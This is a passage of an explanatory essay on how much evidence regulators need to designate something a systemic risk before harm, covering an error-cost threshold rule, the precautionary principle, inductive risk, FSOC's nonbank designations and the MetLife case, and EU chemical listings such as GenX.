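# What Evidence Should Justify Designating a Technology as a Systemic Risk Before It Causes Harm

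## What a designation does and how much proof it needs

In June 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the European Union's financial system as a whole, formally called frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) a source of systemic risk to finance. The Board issued its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) because of what those models could already do in a cyberattack, and it wanted to act before the damage occurred.

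The warning is a mild example of a designation, which is a formal decision by an authorised body to place something on an official list of risks, usually with legal consequences. Authorities designate banks, chemicals, disease outbreaks and, more recently, AI models. Designation is hard when the feared harm has not yet happened, because the authority must decide on evidence that falls short of proof.

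Systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads through a whole system, such as finance, public health or digital infrastructure, rather than staying with one firm or user. For example, a bank's failure is a systemic problem if it stops other banks from paying their debts, but not if only its own shareholders lose money.

Regulators distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, while risk also includes how likely the harm is and how large it would be. Concentrated acid is equally hazardous in a locked store and on a kitchen shelf, but far riskier on the shelf. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which gives guidance on acting under scientific uncertainty, divides risk assessment into four steps. Assessors identify the agent that may do harm, describe the nature and severity of its effects, estimate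 how many people or places it will reach, and then combine these findings to estimate how probable and how severe the harm is. An authority that lists something based on hazard alone can stop after the second step, so it needs much less evidence than one that must complete all four.

The evidentiary threshold is the amount and kind of evidence an authority needs before it may designate a technology. The burden of proof is the duty to supply that evidence, which may fall on the authority or the manufacturer. A legislature can set the two independently. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, which David Gee describes in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, let regulators act against a substance on a "scientific suspicion of risk". A manufacturer who wanted to clear a suspect substance had to show beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe.

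An authority can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, where it designates a technology that later proves not to pose the suspected risk, and a missed warning, where it fails to designate one that later causes the harm that early evidence pointed to.

### From a warning to a ban

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what follows from the designation. The mildest consequence is a public warning, which imposes no duties. The European Systemic Risk Board, for example, urged supervisors and banks to prepare but placed no duty on AI developers. A reporting duty is heavier, since the firm must hand over information it might prefer to keep private. Extra supervision brings inspections and tighter requirements but lets the firm keep operating. A restriction limits who may use the product or for what purpose, and a ban prohibits it altogether. Similar labels can have quite different consequences.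 The EU's AI Act also has a category of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", but it subjects their developers to stricter legal requirements.

The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that the evidence needed to justify an action should depend on the action's consequences. In a passage quoted in the European Environment Agency chapter, he was ready to restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight evidence", because little harm would follow if he was wrong. He wanted "fair evidence" before replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace, and "very strong evidence" before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they disliked.

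That ordering is based on the burden a mistaken measure would impose, without regard to the size of the harm. Cigarettes were the deadliest item on Hill's list, yet Gee counts more than forty years of research and dispute before governments applied what scientists knew about smoking and lung cancer. A usable rule has to weigh the size of the harm against the burden of a mistaken measure.

### The error-cost rule

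Take an authority that must either list something or leave it alone. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a needless listing, and B the loss that a justified listing prevents. If the authority lists, it gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing is the baseline, at zero. Listing is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

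pB > (1 − p)C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and dividing by B + C gives

p > C / (C + B)

The fraction on the right is the evidentiary threshold, expressed as a probability. If a needless listing costs 1 (C) and a justified one saves 99 (B), the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. An authority that listed 100 technologies, each with a 1% chance of being dangerous, could expect about 99 false alarms and still break even. If a justified listing saves only 1, the threshold rises to 1/2, and the authority should list only technologies that are more likely than not to be dangerous. Whether a long record of false alarms shows bad judgement therefore depends on C and B.

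Thresholds across this whole range are in ordinary use. Gee set out a scale of them, with rough probabilities beside the phrases that lawyers and regulators use:

| Strength of evidence | Rough probability | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | Criminal conviction ("beyond all reasonable doubt") |
| Strong | 65–90% | Lasting trade restrictions to protect health under World Trade Organization rules |
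| Moderate | 33–65% | Civil courts ("balance of probabilities"); the European Commission's "reasonable grounds for concern" |
| Weak | 10–33% | Swedish action on a suspect chemical; provisional trade restrictions |
| Very weak | 1–10% | Household fire insurance |

The rule also explains why designations with heavier consequences often, but not always, need stronger evidence. Suppose a needless warning would do 1 unit of harm and a justified one would prevent 9, while a needless ban would do 100 and a justified one would prevent 100. Compared with doing nothing, the warning is worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 10%, and the ban if it exceeds 50%. An authority that could do either should also compare them with each other. Choosing the ban over the warning adds 99 units to the harm done if the danger is not real and 91 to the harm prevented if it is, so the ban is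 better only above 99/190, or about 52%. If the ban would instead prevent 10,000 units, with the other figures unchanged, its threshold falls to about 1%, well below the warning's 10%, because the warning would prevent very little of such a large harm.

### Where the rule falls short

The most obvious gap is that nobody may know p. Decision theorists sort cases by how much people know, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual terms. Under "risk", in a narrower sense than the one above, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. Under "uncertainty", they know the outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities, and under "ignorance", they cannot even list the outcomes. Gee's example of risk is asbestos from 1930, and the example of uncertainty is antibiotics in animal feed from 1965. The example of ignorance is the damage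 that refrigerant and aerosol gases were doing to the ozone layer before 1974, which no one had thought of.

The authority can sometimes apply the rule without a precise p, because it needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, experts whose estimates range from 3% to 40% all have reason to support a listing. If it is 50%, estimates from 30% to 70% don't settle whether to list. Some theorists then turn to maximin, which ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, maximin leads to strange choices. It selects an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid ending up one unit worse off. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit maximin to cases where probabilities are unavailable, gains above the safe minimum matter little, the rejected options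 could have unacceptable outcomes, and the outcomes considered are realistic.

B is the loss that a justified listing prevents, minus what the listing itself costs when the danger is real. In the first example, the danger would do 100 units of damage and the listing costs 1 whether or not the danger is real, so B is 99 if the listing stops all of the damage. If it stops only a tenth, it prevents a loss of 10, B drops to 9, and the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. In the second example, the damage is 2 and the listing costs 1, so a listing that stopped only a tenth of the damage would not be worth having even if everyone were certain of the danger. Evidence that a listing will work is therefore part of the case for it, along with evidence that the danger exists.

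The rule also assumes the authority must designate now or never, when it could wait and learn more. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) addresses the same problem for physicians, who can treat a patient, withhold treatment, or test first. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The physician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests first in between.

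The method also applies to listings. Let C and B both be 1, and suppose a study would settle the question with certainty and cost 0.1, but the delay would lose half of what an immediate listing would save. Studying first is worth 0.5p − 0.1, and listing at once is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The authority should do nothing below 20%, commission the study between 20% and 60%, and list at once above 60%. If B is 99 instead, the study is worth waiting for only when p is between about 0.2% and 1.8%. So when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, the authority should study first only within a narrow range of low probabilities.

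Some studies are not worth running because no result would change the decision. A discussion of exercise testing from the National Academies Press includes a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one. A physician who would treat the patient at either probability gains nothing from the test. An authority that calls for more research before deciding on a designation should be able to name a result that would change its decision.

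### Who decides how much evidence is enough

All of this assumes that someone can give the authority an estimate of p, and philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the last century over whether scientists can produce one without making value judgements. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they cannot. No evidence fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would demand more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner applied the same reasoning to statisticians' habit of accepting a one-in-twenty chance of error, which is a convention with no rigid theoretical basis. Philosophers now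 call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel coined.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) uses Rudner's reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences of error, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because they cannot know how others will use them. Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits them both. Both can use a probability, because each can weigh it against their own stakes. On this account, scientists report p, and the people who have to act supply C and B.

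Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which brings the value judgement back in. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. He conceded that his own view also had problems, because it needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability and did not resemble science as people practise it. Physics textbooks, for example, print Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation.

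*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a more practical difficulty for Jeffrey, using a laboratory case. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and regulators relied on it heavily. A pathologist reread the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings produced different tumour counts, and the members of the 1990 team could not agree among themselves and had to decide by majority vote.

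A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all malignant will make it look more dangerous. The standard way to prevent this bias is to hide the dose from the pathologists, but that could not fully work here because the livers of rats on the higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. The 1990 reading led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation. Douglas argues that scientists had to choose which error to risk long before anyone had a probability to report, and that the officials who later used the numbers never saw those choices.

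The dispute is still open. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Brian MacGillivray has defended value-free risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reply to him that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

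The disagreement matters less for designation than it might seem. An authority that must either list a technology or decline to list it cannot suspend judgement the way Jeffrey would have scientists do, so it has to weigh the consequences of error somewhere in its decision. Jeffrey gives a good reason to publish the estimate of p separately from the decision, and Douglas gives a good reason to publish the judgement calls behind the estimate. The European Commission acknowledged in its Communication that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk. If assessors have already made such assumptions in estimating p, and the authority then applies a 1% threshold because it fears failing to list a dangerous technology, caution counts twice. Unless the estimate and the judgement calls are published, no one can see how much this affected the decision.

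### The precautionary principle

The best-known answer to the question of insufficient proof is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures when the feared damage is serious or irreversible. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle, which removes one excuse for inaction but does not oblige anyone to act. It excludes only a threshold of 100%, which the error-cost rule never produces anyway as long as a justified listing prevents some loss.

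The strong form of the precautionary principle goes further. Its standard statement comes from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this statement alongside the Rio text. It says that authorities should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect have not been established, and that the activity's proponent bears the burden of proof. The threat does not have to be serious or irreversible.

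In its Communication of 2000, the European Commission took a position between the two. It allowed action once a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern", and it called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". It accepted the strong form's reversal of the burden of proof for products that need approval before sale, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, which the law treats as dangerous until the maker shows otherwise. For other products, it let authorities shift the burden case by case but refused to make this a general rule. Measures must be proportionate to the level of protection sought and consistent with earlier ones. Authorities must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as the science develops.

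Who bears the burden of proof matters most when p is unknown. If nobody has studied a product, it stays off the list when the authority must prove danger, but it also stays off the market when the maker must prove safety.

### Five views of the threshold

Views on how much evidence a designation needs fall mainly into five groups. Some financial stability councils have held that harm must be likely and that a listing must be worth its cost. Many chemical regulators treat a serious hazard as sufficient, even when the probability of harm is unknown. In disease outbreaks, the World Health Organization's practice reflects the view that authorities should declare an emergency early, on incomplete evidence, and withdraw the declaration if the danger passes. Instead of estimating risk directly, bank supervisors and the drafters of AI laws often set a threshold for a measurable proxy, such as a bank's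 size or the computing power used to train a model. Advocates of resilience would rather see governments build defences that work against many sources of harm than argue over which technologies to list.

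## The view that harm must be likely and the listing worth its cost

US financial regulators can designate individual companies. A designated company pays for extra supervision and may lose business to rivals that aren't designated, and it is unlikely to recover those losses if the regulator was wrong. Because of this burden, some people argue that an authority should first show that the harm is likely, not just conceivable, and that designation will prevent more loss than it causes.

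They also point out that anyone can describe a chain of events in which a large insurer or a widely used chemical does enormous damage, and that evidence can rarely prove such a chain impossible. An authority that has to show only that harm is possible can therefore list almost anything. Requiring estimates restrains the authority, because other people can check them. A company or a court can do little with a statement that the company's failure "could" be serious, but if a council puts the losses at $50 billion, the company can dispute the figure and a court can ask how the council arrived at it.

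### The Benzene case

The US Supreme Court gave this argument legal force in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted concentration in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had little direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million, so it relied on a policy of treating no exposure to a carcinogen as safe and setting the limit as low as industry could manage.

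Five of the nine justices rejected the new limit. The main opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA first had to find a "significant risk" of harm. Scientists suspected thousands of workplace substances of causing cancer, so OSHA's approach would have let it impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit.

Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by significant. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer would clearly not qualify. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well think the risk significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

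The test is less strict than it sounds, because it involves two different probabilities. A worker's chance of dying could be as low as one in a thousand and still count as a significant risk. OSHA had to show only that such a risk more likely than not existed, and it could lean towards caution when interpreting the data. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, still objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA was able to obtain the evidence, but it did not adopt the limit of 1 part per million again until 1987, seven years after the ruling. The new rule included numerical estimates of the deaths it would prevent.

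### AIG and the power to list companies

In September 2008 the insurance group AIG nearly ran out of cash. One of its units had sold credit default swaps, contracts that obliged it to pay if mortgage investments defaulted. As the housing market fell, the buyers demanded collateral that AIG did not have. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to stop its failure from spreading losses to banks around the world. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance subsidiaries and a federal savings-bank agency supervised the group, but none of them was responsible for protecting the wider financial system.

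Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) links the council's creation to complaints that gaps between regulators had kept them from responding as threats built up before the crisis. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform says AIG was one of the firms whose role in the crisis led Congress to give FSOC its power to designate.

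FSOC can put a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or an asset manager, under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter financial standards. The Act allows this if "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. It also allows it if the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability, even if the company is healthy. At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled.

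Much of the later argument has been about the words "could pose a threat". On the first ground, the probability that a company will damage the economy is the probability q that it gets into distress multiplied by the probability r that its distress then does serious damage. If q is 1% and r is 50%, the result is 0.5%. The Act's wording concerns r, because it covers what distress could do if it occurred. It does not expressly require FSOC to estimate q, and successive councils have disagreed about whether to do so.

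FSOC has designated four companies under this power. It listed AIG and GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013, the insurer Prudential Financial that September, and MetLife, the largest US life insurer, in December 2014. GE Capital then shed more than half its assets and cut its short-term borrowing, and FSOC released it in June 2016. This suggests that a listing can lead a company to reduce the danger it poses, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance. FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, while MetLife got off the list by suing.

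### MetLife v. FSOC

FSOC's members had voted nine to one to list MetLife. Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert, cast the dissenting vote and thought the analysis relied on implausible scenarios. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded the designation. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of company FSOC could list but called the process "fatally flawed", according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memorandum *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC’s “Too-Big-to-Fail” Designation* (2016).

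Her objection about likelihood relied on FSOC's own 2012 guidance, which grouped the evidence under six headings. FSOC was to use size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing a company's services to judge how much damage the company's distress could do. It was to use leverage (reliance on borrowed money), liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed that the company was already in distress and used all six headings to judge the damage. In the terms above, it had promised to consider both q and r but considered only r. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge and explain the change, and FSOC had done neither.

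Collyer also faulted FSOC for not quantifying the losses. Under the 2012 guidance, a threat to financial stability meant an impairment severe enough to cause "significant damage" to the broader economy. FSOC had described how losses might pass from MetLife to its creditors and how forced sales of its assets might disrupt markets. But it had not estimated how large those losses would be or which institutions they would weaken, so it had no basis for deciding whether the damage would be significant.

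Her remaining objection was that FSOC had counted the benefits of designation but deliberately ignored the costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must consider cost. The Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to consider any other risk-related factors it deems "appropriate", and Collyer read the word the same way. MetLife had argued that the cost of designation could make the company more fragile, which would make cost a risk factor as well as a burden.

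The ruling does not establish that harm must be likely. Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) explains that Judge Collyer relied on FSOC's departure from its own guidance and on the Supreme Court's precedent on costs. FSOC could meet the first objection by openly rewriting its guidance, but it could not rewrite the Act. The government appealed and then dropped the case in 2018, so no higher court has decided whether Collyer was right about costs. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, a member of FSOC, described cost-benefit analysis as a legal necessity in a statement for the OCC (2026), the bank regulator he heads, but the appeals courts have yet to test that position.

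### Four versions of the guidance

A group of industry associations complained in a July 2025 letter, SIFMA's *FSOC Non-Bank Guidance (Joint Trades)*, that each administration since 2010 had significantly changed the rules for designation. The latest proposed change, FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* of March 2026, would restore much of the 2019 guidance and add a new step.

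| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of distress | Three of six headings concern vulnerability, but FSOC assumed distress at MetLife | FSOC assesses it | FSOC does not assess it | FSOC assesses it, but distress need not be "reasonably likely" |
| Cost-benefit analysis | No commitment | Benefits must justify costs | No commitment | Benefits must justify costs |
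| Meaning of "threat" | Impairment that would do "significant damage" to the economy | Impairment that would do "severe damage" | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | Impairment that would do "severe damage" |
| Chance to fix the problem first | No formal step | Company hears concerns early and may act on them | As in 2019 | FSOC identifies possible fixes and generally expects action within 180 days |

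To judge the likelihood of distress, FSOC would look at market prices, company accounts, stress tests and the history of similar firms. One possible measure is distance to default, which uses market prices to estimate how close a company's assets are to falling below its debts. FSOC would assume a weak economy and strain across the financial industry. That makes sense for a body concerned with crises, but it raises the estimated likelihood of distress, because companies fail more often in bad times. If members treated the result as the chance of failure in an ordinary year, they would overstate the risk.

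The proposal does not require that distress be likely. FSOC explains that company failures are too unpredictable for such a finding, so it would use the assessment to estimate how much good a designation would do. This is close to the error-cost rule, under which a small probability can justify a listing if the harm is large enough. If a designation would cost $1 billion and the crisis it is meant to prevent would cost $2 trillion, the designation is worth its cost when it lowers the chance of that crisis by more than 1 in 2,000. An analyst who thinks it lowers the chance by 1 in 500 would list the company, and one who thinks 1 in 10,000 would not. Financial crises are too rare for anyone to tell from past cases which analyst is right.

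The costs are also hard to estimate. The Federal Reserve tailors its standards to a company only after FSOC has designated it, so FSOC would have to estimate the cost of rules that do not yet exist. For companies that resemble banks, it might use the cost of the standards for banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Insurers have no comparison that close. Where FSOC could not quantify a cost or benefit, it would explain why and assess it qualitatively. A court could check whether FSOC had given its reasons, but it would often have no reliable figure to compare with FSOC's conclusion.

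The proposal could also count the same regulatory burden against a listing twice. It would add "impediments to economic growth and economic security" to the vulnerabilities that FSOC looks for in the financial system, and FSOC says that undue regulatory burdens could threaten stability. The cost-benefit analysis would count a designation's effects on growth too, so FSOC would need to keep the two assessments separate.

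FSOC acknowledges that changing "substantially impair" to "severe damage" would raise the threshold for designation. It argues that designation should be reserved for the gravest cases because it has other ways to deal with lesser ones. It also distinguishes a "risk", which could do "significant" damage, from a "threat", which could do "severe" damage. The proposal quantifies neither term, and FSOC asked the public what criteria would make damage severe. Without such criteria, two councils could reach opposite conclusions from the same estimate of losses.

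The new step would come after a preliminary review based mostly on public and regulatory information. FSOC would identify how the company or its regulators could address the danger and would generally expect them to do so within 180 days. If they did not, FSOC could move to a full review using the company's own data, followed by a proposed designation, a hearing if the company wanted one, and a final vote. In a U.S. Treasury statement, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*, officials call the step an "off-ramp". It could remove a danger without the expense of a designation, but it could also delay a designation by half a year if the company does too little.

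Before that review, FSOC would normally try what it calls an activities-based approach, asking existing regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurs. This has an advantage when many firms do the same thing, because restricting one of them may just move the business to its rivals. But FSOC can only recommend such measures, and the regulators can refuse. FSOC has a working group on AI, but FSOC can designate a company only if it engages mainly in financial activities, which would normally exclude an AI developer. It could still use the activities-based approach to recommend that regulators change how they supervise banks' use of AI.

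According to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026), the proposal was not yet final on that date, when staff briefed members on the public comments and plans for the 2026 annual report. Treasury's summary of the next meeting, on 29 September, which Newsroom America published as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), does not mention a final version or a new annual report. The 2023 guidance stays in force until FSOC replaces it.

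### An empty list

The main objection to this view is that authorities may never be able to meet the standard it sets. FSOC has not designated a company under this power since MetLife in 2014. In 2023, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said a designation under the 2019 guidance could take six years. FSOC dropped the likelihood and cost-benefit requirements later that year.

In July 2026 the inspectors general who oversee most of FSOC's member agencies published CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). They found that the committee responsible for designations had not met from December 2019 to July 2024, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation, so the committee had no reason to meet. Two other committees had continued to meet and watch for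 threats.

The auditors accepted this explanation. They found no problem with FSOC's efforts to fulfil its mandate and suggested that it change the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review. These findings offer only limited reassurance. Part of the evidence was a questionnaire answered by FSOC's own member agencies, and the auditors declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was sufficient because FSOC was about to replace it. They also did not assess whether any particular company should have been on the list.

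The strict test can't fully explain why the list is empty. The Biden administration designated no companies in its last fourteen months, even though the looser 2023 guidance was in effect. That was a short time for such a process, since the final stage of MetLife's review alone took about seventeen months. The MetLife ruling may also have made officials more cautious, whatever the guidance said.

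An empty list doesn't prove that FSOC missed a dangerous company, either. In March 2020, investors rushed to turn their holdings into cash, and the Federal Reserve had to support money market funds and the market for US government debt. Much of the strain came from many funds and investors selling at once, so listing one of them would have done little to prevent it. That episode supports FSOC's case for regulating activities first, but it is little evidence about companies as closely tied to the rest of the financial system as AIG was.

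Public comments on the 2026 proposal were divided. The fund managers' association ICI (2026) called it "a welcome and necessary course correction", and the asset manager BlackRock (2026) called it a meaningful improvement on the 2023 guidance. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organisation partly funded by corporations, described the activities-first approach and the cost-benefit test as important criteria. Many of the supporters have a direct interest in a higher bar for designation, since BlackRock and many of ICI's members are nonbank financial companies, the kind that FSOC can designate. Their argument about the burden on listed firms may still be right, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to want independent estimates of the cost.

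Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed the proposal in a joint letter with the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the environmental group Sierra Club. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026) argues that a cost-benefit test will favour inaction, because a company can calculate its compliance costs far more easily than FSOC can value a crisis that never happens. This is a serious objection to any rule that counts only measurable costs and benefits. FSOC's proposal does allow for unquantified benefits, but these may carry less weight in court than a precise cost, especially after the MetLife ruling.

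The letter also points out that Bear Stearns, an investment bank that collapsed in 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, seemed to be in good financial condition just before they failed. Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows how little warning a council may get, though it does not show a gap in FSOC's list, because the bank was already under supervision. If signs of distress appear only days before a collapse, a designation that depends on them will come too late to be useful. FSOC partly addresses this problem by refusing to require that distress be "reasonably likely", provided members do not treat a low estimate of likelihood as a reason to stop considering designation.

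FSOC concedes that putting activities first and performing a cost-benefit analysis may delay action against a threat that a designation would handle better, and it lists this as one of the proposal's main drawbacks. The proposal would leave intact FSOC's emergency power under the Dodd-Frank Act to act without the usual notice and hearing. FSOC could use that power against a danger its members had already recognised, but the power would not help them recognise one sooner.

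## The view that a serious hazard is enough

Chemical regulators can often list a substance as hazardous without estimating how likely it is to harm anyone. The judge in the MetLife case faulted FSOC for not assessing likelihood because FSOC had committed to doing so in its own guidance, but many chemical laws don't require regulators to make that assessment.

One argument for listing on hazard alone is that exposure changes after the decision. An exposure estimate describes how people use a product now, but sales grow, makers find new uses, and buyers switch chemicals when one is restricted. How quickly a molecule breaks down, or whether it damages DNA, does not depend on the market. Regulators also often lack a good exposure estimate. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) identifies hazards even where the risk looks low. In the preamble to its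 *Monographs*, IARC (2019) explains that low-level exposure may be widespread and that exposure in many populations is unknown.

Some harm also can't be undone. Suppose a factory releases one tonne of a chemical into a lake every year. If half of the chemical breaks down every two months, the amount in the lake levels off at about a quarter of a tonne, and half of that is gone two months after the factory stops. If the half-life is ten years, the amount climbs towards 14 tonnes, and half of what has built up is still there ten years after the factory stops. A regulator who finds out late that the chemical is toxic has therefore lost much more if it is long-lived. In the error-cost rule, waiting for better evidence reduces B, the loss that a listing can still prevent, and reduces it most for long-lived substances.

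Supporters also point out that a regulator who insists on proof of harm can act only after people have been harmed. The most convincing evidence that a chemical causes cancer in people, for example, comes from studies of people who were exposed to it and developed cancer, often decades later. Animal and laboratory studies can give an earlier warning, but they are much better at showing that a substance can do harm than at predicting how many people it will harm.

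### Substances of very high concern

Article 57 of the EU's main chemicals law, *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as REACH, sets out when authorities may identify a "substance of very high concern". Points (a) to (c) cover substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, if the evidence puts them in the top two categories of the EU's separate classification law (effects known or presumed to occur in humans). Point (d) covers substances that are persistent (slow to break down), bioaccumulative (prone to build up in living things) and toxic. Point (e) covers substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and it requires no evidence of toxicity. As the lake example shows, a legislature might want this because if such a substance later turns out to be toxic, it will already be in the environment and in people's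 bodies, and nobody will be able to remove it quickly.

Point (f) covers other substances, case by case. It requires "scientific evidence of probable serious effects" on health or the environment, and those effects must raise an "equivalent level of concern" to the substances in points (a) to (e). The word "probable" concerns what the substance can do rather than how many people it will harm. As in the Benzene case, an authority may need good evidence of a danger without having to show that any particular person is likely to suffer from it.

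The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) puts the substances on a candidate list. Suppliers must then tell business customers, and consumers who ask, when a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance. The European Commission may later move the substance to Annex XIV of the law, after which companies need an authorisation to keep using it. Listing may drive customers away, but it burdens suppliers far less than a ban, so the error-cost rule would usually allow listing on weaker evidence.

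HFPO-DA, a group of chemicals better known as GenX, was an important test of point (f). Manufacturers of non-stick coatings adopted them to replace PFOA, a related chemical. According to the Food Packaging Forum (2022), the EU declared PFOA a substance of very high concern in 2013, and a global ban followed in 2019. In March 2019, the Netherlands proposed adding HFPO-DA to ECHA's candidate list. ECHA's committee of member states agreed unanimously in June, and ECHA added the group in July.

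HFPO-DA did not fit any of points (a) to (e). ECHA lacked the evidence to conclude that it causes cancer in humans, and did not rely on its building up in the body. ECHA relied instead on animal studies that found effects on the liver, kidneys, blood, immune system and development, together with the chemical's behaviour in the environment. HFPO-DA persists, dissolves easily in water, hardly sticks to soil and can travel a long way, so people may keep taking it in through their drinking water.

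Chemours, which supplies the chemical HFPO-DA in the EU, lost in the General Court in 2022 and appealed. It argued that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) should have applied the classification law's criteria for reproductive harm and compared HFPO-DA with known carcinogens. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected these arguments in *Chemours Netherlands v ECHA* (2023). It held that the criteria were relevant but not decisive, that "equivalent" concern need not be identical, and that ECHA could compare HFPO-DA with persistent pollutants instead.

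The parties also disagreed about what makes an effect irreversible. Chemours used the toxicologist's definition, under which damage is irreversible if an organ does not recover once exposure stops. ECHA replied that exposure to a chemical that stays in the water may not stop. The Court let ECHA take this into account, so a decision that is mainly about hazard also includes some information about exposure.

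The Court was most permissive about evidence that ECHA had called too weak to establish a serious effect. It allowed ECHA to count the chemical's potential to cause cancer, and even its "as yet unknown" effects, when judging the overall level of concern, because point (f) contains two conditions. Authorities must establish serious effects from the substance's own properties, but they may consider a wider range of information when deciding whether those effects are concerning enough. An unknown effect can therefore support a listing but cannot justify one by itself.

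EU judges overturn complex scientific assessments only for a manifest error or a misuse of power, so the ruling doesn't show that ECHA's evidence was strong. The Court of Justice also noted that point (f) gives no criterion for when an effect is serious. Much therefore depends on the committee of member states. If its members disagree, ECHA cannot list the substance and the decision passes to the Commission. The courts have continued to accept such listings. Agence Europe's *EU General Court confirms ECHA's decision identifying melamine* reports a July judgment that upheld ECHA's 2022 listing of melamine for probable serious effects on health and the environment.

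### The Stockholm Convention

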